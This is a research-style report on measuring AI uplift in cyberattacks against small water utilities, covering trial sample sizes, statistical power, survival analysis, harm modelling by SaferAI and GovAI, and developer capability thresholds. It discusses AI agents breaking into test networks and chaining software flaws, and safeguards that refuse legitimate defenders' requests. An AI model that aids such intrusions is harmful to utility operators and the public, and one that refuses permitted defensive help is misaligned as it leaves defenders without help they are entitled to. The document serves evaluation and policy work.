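n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the researchers expect. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

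For a rise from 20 to 38 percent, the first term is 7.84, the second is 0.16 + 0.2356 = 0.3956, and the squared difference is 0.0324. The result is 95.7, which rounds up to 96 attacker-defender pairs per group. The other rows below use the worked example.

| What researchers want to detect | Rates | Contests per group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uplift, clerk without AI | 20% and 45% | 52 |
| Attacker uplift, clerk with AI | 12% and 30% | 77 |
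| An 18-point gain from 20% | 20% and 38% | 96 |
| Effect of the clerk's AI on an attacker with AI | 45% and 30% | 160 |
| Net uplift | 20% and 30% | 291 |
| Defender uplift, attacker without AI | 20% and 12% | 326 |
| Interaction | All four | 1,157 |

Estimating the interaction takes so many contests because the estimate combines the random error of all four groups. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows, its variance is the sum of the four groups' variances, each divided by the size of its group. The calculation for the water trial is therefore 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2475 + 0.1056 + 0.21) ÷ 0.07², which gives about 1,157 contests in each of the four groups, or 4,628 in total.

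The common rule that an interaction takes four times the sample of a main effect gives far too small a sample here. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the rule for an interaction as large as the main effect. In the worked example, the attacker's AI adds 21.5 points on average, and the interaction is a third as large. Detecting the average effect takes 31 contests per group, and detecting the interaction takes about 37 times as many.

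Some medical trials avoid the problem by assuming that the treatments don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, which tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. The investigators assumed that the two drugs worked independently, so they could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug. The same assumption in the water trial would give an attacker uplift of 21.5 points, which is too low against clerks without AI and too high against clerks with it. The assumption is also hard to justify when the attacker's agent and the clerk's chatbot may both be working on the same weak password.

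A better approach is to accept a rough estimate of the interaction. With 100 contests per group, the worked example would give an estimate of −7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −24 to +10. That would rule out a very large interaction in either direction, which nobody can do now.

Researchers can also shift some contests from the group in which only the clerk has AI to the other groups. If they ran 40 contests there and 120 in each of the others, the margin of error on the interaction would rise only from 16.7 to 17.3 points, and the margin on net uplift would fall from 11.9 to 10.9. Ten contests in that group would be too few, because the margin on the interaction would rise to 24 points.

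### Why a trial of RAND's size can miss a real effect

In a trial with 157 participants, Aguirre and colleagues found an 18-point gain among novices on the easiest attack chain. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If the true success rates were 38 percent with AI and 20 percent without, the trial would have had only a 43 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between these groups.

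If the observed effect were exactly 18 points, the confidence interval would run from about −2 to +38, which includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the one observed. Pooling all 157 people into a single comparison would raise the power to about 71 percent, but it would no longer distinguish novices from technical participants.

Experiments in other fields can also have low statistical power. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) reports on an experiment about racial discrimination in access to justice that estimated an effect of 18.75 points. A repeat with the same precision would have only a 53 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

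Small trials are normal in research on AI uplift. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups can reliably detect a rise from 20 percent to about 44 percent, but not a much smaller one.

Since clerks are scarce, it may be more realistic to start from the number available and calculate the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) mentions this approach as an alternative. With 60 clerks, half of them with AI, and one AI-assisted attack on each, researchers could reliably detect an effect only if the chatbot cut attack success from 45 percent to about 14 percent or lower, preventing more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

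*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent for new claims about AI, because early studies set precedents and false alarms could mislead policy. That would raise the number of contests needed to test for net uplift from 291 to about 493 per group. The concern is fair, but with so few clerks to recruit, a clearly reported interval would be more useful to most readers than a pass or fail at either threshold.

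Some researchers don't think uplift studies should be designed around statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is presented as a descriptive study that aims to understand how uplift happens and how different people use AI. That aim is a good reason to run a small study first. Watching ten clerks could reveal that they all get stuck waiting for the vendor, which a success rate wouldn't show. However, a study that small couldn't determine whether net uplift is positive.

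### Floor and ceiling effects

If unaided attackers already succeed 97 percent of the time, AI can add at most 3 percentage points, so uplift will look close to zero however capable the AI is. This is a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, the task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI.

RAND's harder challenges have produced both: a floor for people with 2025 chatbots, and a ceiling when Sperisen and colleagues ran agents on them.

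Experts are poor at predicting how hard a task will be. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the control group in Hong and colleagues' trial would finish the core tasks, whereas only 6.6 percent did. But growing cells, which experts had expected to be difficult for novices, was much easier than planned.

A pilot with 20 unaided novices would be a better guide for the water trial. If none or all of them succeed, the network needs to be reviewed. Even then, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent.

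Researchers should keep the mix of networks realistic and report results separately for easy, medium and hard ones, rather than automatically adjusting the difficulty until about half the attackers succeed. If an unaided novice could break into most real utilities, then AI adds little to the chance of a break-in, and a trial on harder networks would show an uplift that doesn't exist outside the trial. On easy networks, time to compromise may still show an effect of AI that success rates can't.

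### Attacks that never finish

The average time among successful attackers leaves out every failure, which was the problem with Hack The Box's speed figures. Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers developed to study survival, includes the failures. For each attacker, researchers record either when the attack succeeded or that it had not succeeded by the end of the trial.

Suppose four attackers in each group have five days. With AI, three succeed, after one, two and four days, and the fourth doesn't. Without AI, one succeeds after three days and the other three don't.

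| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among those who succeeded | 2.3 days | 3 days | 0.7 days |
| Average counting failures as five days | 3 days | 4.5 days | 1.5 days |

The second row is a simple version of restricted mean survival time. Hong and colleagues used this measure and found that people with AI succeeded at the cell-growing task about six days sooner. They found no significant difference in timing for the other tasks or the core sequence as a whole.

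With this method, researchers should handle people who stop early according to why they stopped. If an attacker's laptop breaks on the second day, nobody knows what would have happened next, and the analysis can treat the remaining time as missing. But giving up is one way attacks fail, so if an attacker gives up on the second day, the researchers should record that the attack had not succeeded by day five. They should do the same when a clerk notices an intruder and locks them out, because treating that attack as unfinished would leave out the clerk's success.

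### Repeated attacks on one clerk's network

An agent can attack copies of a clerk's network many times for very little money, while each clerk in the water trial would cost about $2,000 in pay and cover.

Repeated attacks on one network are not independent observations, because they all test the same clerk's work. Suppose 20 clerks have AI and 20 don't, and an agent attacks each clerk's network 50 times. If the attack always succeeds unless the network has a secured login, the last 49 attacks on each network add no information. Treating all 2,000 attacks as independent would give the 15-point difference between 45 and 30 percent a margin of error of about 4 points, when the true margin is about 30.

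Real results will usually fall somewhere between total agreement and none. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 1 if every attack on the same clerk's network ends the same way, and 0 if those attacks are no more alike than attacks on different clerks' networks. With m attacks per clerk, the number of clerks needed in each group is

clerks = n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m

where n comes from the earlier formula. This table shows the number of clerks per group needed to detect a fall from 45 to 30 percent:

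| Attacks per clerk | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 45 | 88 | 146 |
| 50 | 35 | 82 | 144 |

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and each attack costs $20. With one attack per clerk, the study would need 320 clerks across the two groups and cost about $646,000. With ten attacks per clerk, it would need 176 clerks and cost about $387,000, or 40 percent less. Going from ten attacks to 50 would reduce the number of clerks by only 12, and the extra attacks would cost more than those clerks. Researchers can run a pilot to get a rough value of ρ before they choose the number of clerks and attacks.

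The analysis can be simple. Researchers turn the ten attacks on each clerk's network into one success rate, then compare the rates for clerks with and without AI. They should not exclude a clerk as an outlier if all ten attacks succeeded, because that clerk may be the sort of person the trial is meant to study.

Agents can stand in only for attackers who have AI, and only if novices add little to what the agent does alone. Contests with unaided attackers still need people, which limits how far the cost of measuring net uplift can fall. Even if researchers knew the 30 percent rate perfectly, they would need about 126 independent contests between unaided attackers and unaided clerks to detect a 10-point difference.

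When attackers with and without AI face copies of the same clerk's network, a careless clerk makes the attack easier for both, so differences between clerks largely cancel out of the comparison. Using copies therefore makes the estimates of attacker uplift and the interaction more precise, but not the comparison between clerks with and without AI.

Results can also cluster by network. If several clerks look after the same one of the 20 network designs, their results will be alike for reasons unrelated to AI, so each design should go equally often to clerks with and without AI. Results from an attacker who tries several utilities are also related. *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for studies in which the same people meet the same items. In simulations aiming for 90 percent power, the formula achieved 88 to 90 percent.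 It suits outcomes measured on a scale, such as hours lost. For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers can simulate the whole trial a few thousand times and count how often it detects the effect.

### Multiple comparisons

A trial with six outcomes and three effects of interest (attacker uplift, defender uplift and net uplift) involves 18 significance tests. If AI made no difference to any outcome and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level would be 60 percent. The outcomes overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5 percent.

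Choosing whom to include in the analysis gives researchers another chance to find a significant result. In the laboratory trial's cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had committed to the first analysis in advance and reported both. Without that commitment, readers couldn't have known whether the second analysis was the planned one.

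The water trial should likewise count everyone in the group they were assigned to. The clerks who drop out may be the ones the chatbot confused most, so leaving them out could make the chatbot look better than it is.

One way to correct for multiple tests is to divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.8 percent for six outcomes. Hong and colleagues chose not to adjust their secondary results because each task involved a separate laboratory skill. That argument is weaker for the water trial, where a successful attack also causes lost hours and a recovery problem. The simplest policy is to test the registered main outcome at 5 percent and report the others with intervals, without saying whether they are significant.

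### Reporting a null result

Suppose the trial runs 100 contests with AI on neither side and 100 with AI on both, and attackers succeed 20 times without AI and 24 times with it. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the attackers' success rate runs from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 15, so the result is consistent with the 10-point net uplift in the worked example.

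The report should therefore put the interval and the largest effect it leaves possible next to the main finding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* likewise asks researchers to be clear about what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show. For this trial, a fair summary would be:

> Among attackers and clerks with no security training, the attack success rate over five days was an estimated 4 percentage points higher when both sides were given AI than when neither was. The results do not rule out an increase of 15 points.

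Hong and colleagues reported that the AI group's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They conclude in the abstract that AI "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That is a little too strong for the main outcome alone, because the interval is consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate.

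To show that AI makes little difference, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If a rise of 10 percentage points in the attackers' success rate would be unacceptable, the whole confidence interval for the rise has to lie below 10 points. When the true rate is 20 percent with or without AI, a study needs about 251 contests per group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out such a rise, nearly as many as it would need to detect one.

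A non-significant interaction needs the same treatment. In the worked example, with 100 contests per group, the interval for the interaction included zero. But assuming the interaction was zero would overstate net uplift by 7 points if someone later combined separate estimates of attacker and defender uplift.

Even a precise null result covers only the attack the researchers tested. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on others. A water-system trial with an exposed login might find no uplift because novices can get in without AI, even if the same AI would let them exploit outdated software that they couldn't exploit on their own.

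## Turning trial results into an estimate of harm

A trial might show that AI raises an attacker's chance of breaking into a water utility from 2 to 3 percent. The resulting harm also depends on how many people attack utilities, how often they try and how much damage each success does, and a trial provides little evidence about the first two. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published one of the first systematic attempts to combine all of these factors.

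### SaferAI's calculation

Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Their most fully documented case is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. They estimate that, without AI, 10 criminal groups each attempt 200 of these attacks a year. About 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $0.8 million. Multiplying these figures gives total losses of about $102 million a year.

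The 6.4 percent comes from nine steps, each with an estimated chance of success between 50 and 90 percent. An attacker has to complete all nine, so most attacks fail even though no single step is very hard.

The number of groups is much less certain. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 ransomware affiliates (criminals who use another gang's software) and multiplied by roughly estimated shares, such as the proportion that target firms of this size. They think the true number could be anywhere from 1 to 40. That range alone would put the total anywhere from about $10 million to $410 million.

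Three methods of estimating the number of attempts per year gave 150, 350 and 400, and the paper used 200. The estimate of 350 was based on a success rate of about 10 percent. With the paper's own success rate of 6.4 percent, it would have been nearly 550.

To account for AI, experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, assuming attackers had a model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. A computer then picked an expert, drew a value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. It repeated this many thousands of times with different experts and values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

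Nine human experts did this for the small-firm ransomware case. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked its answers for implausible values. In the one case where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because probabilities can't exceed 100 percent, while estimates of quantities have no upper limit.

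The simulated experts' estimates of harm from ransomware attacks on small firms, given the AI available in late 2025, ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, excluding the lowest and highest 5 percent.

### Main results

AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for OC1 attackers who use phishing to redirect a company's payments, but Murray and colleagues found that increases were not consistently larger for either low-level or high-level attackers.

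Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools of the time would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which can lower an average by cutting off high values. The falls may therefore be due more to how the simulated experts made their estimates than to the effects of AI.

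No single factor drove the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that attackers would hold back for fear of the police or for lack of infrastructure, but Amazon's intruder did not. Their prediction is weak evidence about novices, because the model tended to give low estimates of quantities and the reasons it gave fit a ransomware gang better than someone with a laptop and an AI agent.

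SaferAI's models also hold defences constant, because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Attackers probably will adopt it faster than the clerk, but with defences held constant, the models estimate attacker uplift, not net uplift. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### The missing pairing

| Attack | Attacker | Typical target |
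|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Small and medium organisations, including clinics and schools |
| Stealing and selling logins | OC2 | Small and medium firms |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies |
| Ransomware, small firm | OC3 | Firms with 75 to 250 employees |
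| Ransomware, large firm | OC3 | Firms with up to a few thousand employees |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | OC4 | Power company with about 500,000 customers |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | Power company with 7 to 9 million customers |
| Espionage | OC5 | Large defence contractor |

The table includes low-skill attackers and small organisations, but only for crimes committed for money. Every attacker who sabotages infrastructure in these scenarios operates at OC4, the capability level of a leading state institution. Even the "small" power company has over a hundred times as many customers as the clerk's water utility.

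Murray and colleagues deliberately excluded scenarios they considered unrealistic. These included amateurs attacking infrastructure, because they judged hobby hackers "generally not able to attack critical infrastructure targets".

This exclusion was already doubtful for small operators when it was made, because CISA's advisory on the hacktivists, including the novices of Sector16, came out the same month. RAND's retest with an agent and the results from the British range with industrial controls make it harder to defend. Neither shows that a novice with AI can disrupt a working utility, but together with the recorded break-ins, they are enough reason to model the possibility.

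The exclusion is easier to defend for large, well-protected targets. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, consider it very challenging to cause physical damage through a cyberattack. One of their examples is Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. A former head of the CIA estimated the total cost of that operation at $1 billion to $2 billion. An attacker needs far less money to cut off a clerk's remote view of two pumps.

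SaferAI reports uplift as a ratio, which would require dividing by zero if no amateur ever attacked infrastructure without AI. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem, giving the example of script kiddies attacking the controls of a uranium plant. Researchers can avoid it by reporting the difference in harm instead, but they would still have to guess how many amateurs would start attacking. Water utilities are an easier case because amateurs have already broken into some of them with no recorded use of AI.

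### What a trial would miss

Suppose amateurs attack small water utilities, and AI changes three of the four factors. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 400 | 2 times |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 100 | 2 times |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $40,000 | $40,000 | None |
| Yearly harm | $8 million | $48 million | 6 times |

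A trial would detect the 1.5-fold rise in the chance of success but miss the fourfold rise in attempts, from 10,000 to 40,000. Someone who combined the trial's result with the old number of attempts would estimate the harm at $12 million, a quarter of the correct figure.

Harm can also rise when the clerks have AI. Suppose their chatbots bring the attackers' success rate back down to 2 percent. Net uplift is then zero, but yearly harm is $32 million, four times what it was before either side had AI. If the chatbots also halved the damage by helping clerks restore service sooner, harm would be $16 million, still twice the original figure.

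Even a perfect trial would leave most of the uncertainty about harm. Suppose that, with AI, 200 to 2,000 attackers could make 50 to 200 attempts each per year, with a success rate of 2 to 5 percent and an average harm of $40,000 per success. Yearly harm could then be anywhere from $8 million to $800 million. If a trial established that the success rate was exactly 3 percent, the range would still be $12 million to $480 million.

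Some of the money for a larger trial might therefore be better spent on counting attackers. Researchers could put fake utility login pages on the internet and record how many intruders try them and how often. The researchers would have trouble telling novices from experts, or one busy intruder from several, but a rough count repeated every few months would still show whether attempts were rising.

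An "attempt" also has to mean the same thing in the count as in the trial. Murray and colleagues found a figure of 493 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2022, or about 160,000 for each of roughly 3,000 criminals. They suspect that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan. In the water trial, an attempt is up to five days of work by someone who has been offered several utilities with exposed logins. Multiplying that person's success rate by a count of automated scans would give a total that is far too high.

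### What multiplication leaves out

**Shared suppliers.** Suppose 1,000 utilities each have an independent 1 percent chance of an outage every year. About ten have one in a typical year, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose instead that the only risk is an attack on a monitoring company they all use. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of such an attack, and it would cause an outage at every utility. The average is still ten outages a year, but most years have none, and a year with an attack has 1,000.

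At $40,000 per outage, average harm is $400,000 a year in both cases. But each outage would probably cost more in the bad year, because the vendor's technicians could not visit 1,000 sites at once. If the cost per outage tripled, the bad year would cost $120 million, and the average would rise to $1.2 million a year. A calculation that treats each success as a separate event with a fixed cost would leave out this increase.

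One of SaferAI's own examples involves a shared supplier. For data theft from small organisations, Murray and colleagues cite the breach of PowerSchool, which supplies software to schools. They accept that rare, very costly attacks may account for much of the expected harm and that experts find it hard to allow for such attacks. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. A state with hundreds of utilities on one provider would find that far more useful than an average.

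**Loss of water or care.** SaferAI converts all harm into dollars, and Halstead and Righetti leave out effects on health. If a clinic turned patients away for two days, such an estimate would mainly include its lost income and repair bill. Researchers can report these effects in their own units. In the invented example, AI raises the number of successful attacks from 200 to 1,200. If one success in 100 cut off water to 2,000 households for two days, the loss would rise from 8,000 household-days to 48,000, which readers can recognize as serious without agreeing on a price for a day without water.

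Multiplying the number of attacks by the success rate can overstate the benefit of a defense if attackers switch targets. Suppose 100 attackers each choose a utility at random and succeed 30 percent of the time. A state then protects half of the utilities, which cuts the success rate there to 10 percent. Multiplying attacks by success rates gives a drop from 30 successful attacks to 20. But if attackers can see which utilities are protected and avoid them, there will still be 30.

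The number of attackers can also change. Easy profits would attract more of them, and widespread protection might lead some to give up. SaferAI's calculation treats the four factors as independent, so it includes neither effect.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

One critic of SaferAI's method thinks it would be better to describe a new AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it will do each year. Experts could then allow for things the formula omits, such as a surge in attacks once they become profitable, or better defences once losses grow. They could also use everything known about the model instead of only its scores on two benchmarks.

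Krys, who co-wrote the SaferAI report, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When asked a broad one, they may imagine quite different attacks without realising it. Splitting up the estimate also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But Krys was not sure that these benefits remain once all the narrow estimates are multiplied together, and would like to try both methods. Expense is an obstacle, since the human estimates for a single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

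SaferAI also found it easier to get experts to agree on narrow questions. The critic rightly considers this a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the factors, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason for detailed numbers, which is that people can check them later. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, reviewers can look for the mistake. Predictions about small operators would be hard to check at the moment, because official figures miss so many of the attacks on them.

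Splitting up the estimate makes sense for the water utility because a trial can replace one of the guesses with data. Researchers should still ask a few experts to estimate the total before showing them the calculation. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the experts may have thought of something the calculation leaves out.

### GovAI's estimate for worms

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, used both methods to study computer worms, malicious programs that spread between machines by themselves. They focused on worms that destroy or lock up data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

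Halstead and Righetti started from an imaginary trial result in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an "elite exploit". This is one that works on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker a high level of control and doesn't need the victim to click on anything. They consider developing such an exploit the main obstacle to launching a major worm. They assumed that anyone could download the AI and use it without safeguards.

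Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to. If the results for the five classes are p₁ to p₅, then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

The estimate uses the chance that at least one class of attacker releases a major worm in a given year, so a year in which two classes attack is counted only once. If two classes each have an independent 10 percent chance, the combined chance is 19 percent, not 20. Multiplying the combined chance by the damage from one worm, estimated at between $1 billion and $150 billion, gives the expected harm. The estimate covers only the first major worm because that worm could lead to either better defences or copycat attacks.

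In this model, the imaginary trial result would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. Halstead and Righetti also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters about the risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimates of total damage rose two- to fivefold.

The two methods broadly agree, but they don't confirm each other independently. The same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same briefing, and Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures for the risk model themselves. Only eight experts took part in the first round and four in the second. The results are a useful guide to whether the harm is in the millions or the billions, and Halstead and Righetti claim no more than that.

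The approach would suit the water trial. Before the trial starts, researchers could ask experts how much yearly harm they would expect if net uplift were zero, 10 points or 30 points. Nobody could then adjust the interpretation to fit the result.

GovAI's model has no separate factor for the number of attackers, and Halstead and Righetti now think it might have been better to include one. This matters most for amateurs, because Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests there are about a million hobbyist hackers in the world, compared with about five states at the top level. If AI made one hobbyist in 1,000 both able and willing to attack water utilities, there would be 1,000 attackers, five times as many as in the invented example without AI.

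Worms can also let a low-skill attacker cause the kind of simultaneous failure that a shared supplier can cause. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines, until better security made this much harder. A worm can infect the clerk's utility even if the worm's author has never heard of it.

Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest in the first three months or so after the release of a more capable model. AI would help people write both exploits and fixes faster, but users would still take time to install the fixes. They think 90 percent of updates to widely used software are probably installed within two weeks to three months. The office computer that runs the clerk's pump software can't take updates at all, so it would stay at risk after that period.

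## Deciding which pairings should set capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which an AI developer has committed to take further safety measures. Most published thresholds for cyberattacks either assume a well-protected victim or don't describe the victim. A model could therefore make thousands of small water utilities easier to break into without clearly crossing any of these thresholds.

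### What the thresholds assume

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a comparison of its members' cyber thresholds as of that January. The table lists each threshold's assumptions about attackers and defenders.

| Developer and level | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened targets" in one version, not stated in the other |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model itself | "Hardened real world critical systems" or "hardened targets" |
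| Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model itself | A "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | The model itself | Users of popular "security-best-practices software" |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Not stated | "Individuals or corporations" facing scams, skill not stated |
| Microsoft, High | "Low-to-medium skilled actor" | Not stated, though targets include critical infrastructure |
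| Microsoft, Critical | "Low-skilled actor", or a well-resourced expert | Not stated for the low-skilled actor, "hardened targets" for the expert |
| Amazon | "Moderately skilled actor" | Not stated |

Every threshold that specifies the victim's level of protection sets it high. Meta's examples are a fully patched network and multi-factor authentication, and the clerk's utility has neither.

When a threshold doesn't specify the defender, the developer has to decide whether small operators count. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could include thousands of small break-ins. Anthropic's threshold covers "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and guessing a weak password isn't sophisticated, even if it lets an attacker stop the pumps. Its mention of "hard-to-detect" intrusions also suggests a victim who is trying to detect them.

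The Forum describes the frameworks as mostly concerned with low-skilled attackers, but of the thresholds in the table, only Microsoft's mention such an attacker. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations, far more than the grudge-holder has.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, has a middle tier for models that give substantial uplift to "small organizations". These organisations are the attackers, not defenders like the utility.

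OpenAI's thresholds may soon change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document that contains them (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, it still used the existing definition of Critical when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that threshold.

The evidence for that decision came from automated tests and from experts who set Astra to work on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The tests included no untrained users and no defenders. A model that can do this is unlikely to struggle with a weak password, but we can't tell from these tests how much it would help a novice attacker or whether a clerk using a chatbot could keep that novice out.

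### Novices against novices

The pairing of novice attackers with novice defenders has the most people on both sides. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggested there are about a million hobbyist hackers, and the United States alone has 156,000 public water systems. The Forum lists as an open question whether thresholds should count "cumulative" uplift, where many novices each gain a little, as well as uplift that helps one attacker carry out an enormous attack. A threshold for novices against novices would count cumulative uplift.

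AI will probably also make a difference against weak defenders before it does against strong ones, because the attacks are easier. This early warning might be short, though. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. By February 2026 the company was treating a model as High, and by September it had one at Critical. A threshold for weak targets might have come only a few months before the one for reasonably hardened targets.

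A few months matter more to a utility that replaces its pump controllers every couple of decades than to a software company that can issue a fix overnight. Martin reported that Richard Horne of the NCSC expects incidents to rise and blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated "for far too long". Small operators have more of these weaknesses than most organisations and will be among the last to remove them.

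There are four serious objections to this pairing.

**The damage is usually small.** OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. If each break-in cost $40,000, an invented figure, it would take 25,000 break-ins to reach $1 billion, and those might count as separate incidents. One reply is that the total matters to the public however many incidents it comes from, and that one careless intruder at the wrong clinic could still kill someone. This is a good reason to track the pairing but a weaker reason to delay a model's release, since developers have limited staff and also have to prevent disasters.

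**Many of these attacks already work without AI.** The hacktivists reached water controls with no recorded help from AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that even advanced models that reached real systems during tests last summer mostly used basic means, such as exposed login details. Restricting AI does not protect a target that would fall anyway, but AI can still help a novice break into slightly better-protected targets or attack many more of the weakest ones. An uplift threshold already excludes attacks that would have succeeded without AI, provided it counts the number of attacks as well as the success rate.

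**Available models may already have passed the threshold.** RAND's retest used a commercial agent that anyone could buy. Open models trail the best models by four to six months, according to AISI reporting cited in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. By that estimate, the open models of December 2026 are roughly as capable as the best models of last summer, so some can probably do what RAND's agent did. Withholding the next commercial model would not take that ability away from anyone, which seems to rule out using the pairing to decide whether to release a model. The threshold could still prompt other measures, such as help for the people now exposed.

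**Strict limits could deny help to defenders.** In the worked example from the sample-size calculations, attacks succeed 30 percent of the time when both sides have AI. Limits could change that in three ways:

| Who loses access to AI | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Only the attacker | 12% |
| Both | 20% |
| Only the clerk | 45% |

The last row could happen if the attacker switches to an open model and the clerk, who has never heard of open models, just gets refusals. In principle, a developer can block break-ins and still allow the harmless help that the clerk mostly needs, such as help with changing a password, closing an exposed login or deciding what to ask the vendor. In practice, safeguards are less precise. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity. Researchers should therefore test safeguards on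 clerks as well as attackers.

### Experts against weak defenders

A professional can probably already get into the clerk's utility, so AI may barely change the chance of success, but it can let one team attack more utilities in a night. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI probably won't change attackers' goals but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate at greater scale.

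This pairing covers attacks that harm many victims at once, such as a hostile state cutting off hundreds of utilities during a crisis, or a ransomware gang locking the records of every clinic that uses the same software. The threat is real, since RUSI reported that the NCSC already links most incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure to states. Horne has also said that governments are increasingly behind the highest-impact attacks, while ransomware and other crime remain the most common risk (Daily Maverick, 2026).

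Even so, the Forum found that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI. It suggests such groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. But norms do little to protect small operators, because criminal gangs don't follow them and, if Iran was behind the July attacks on American water systems, some states don't either.

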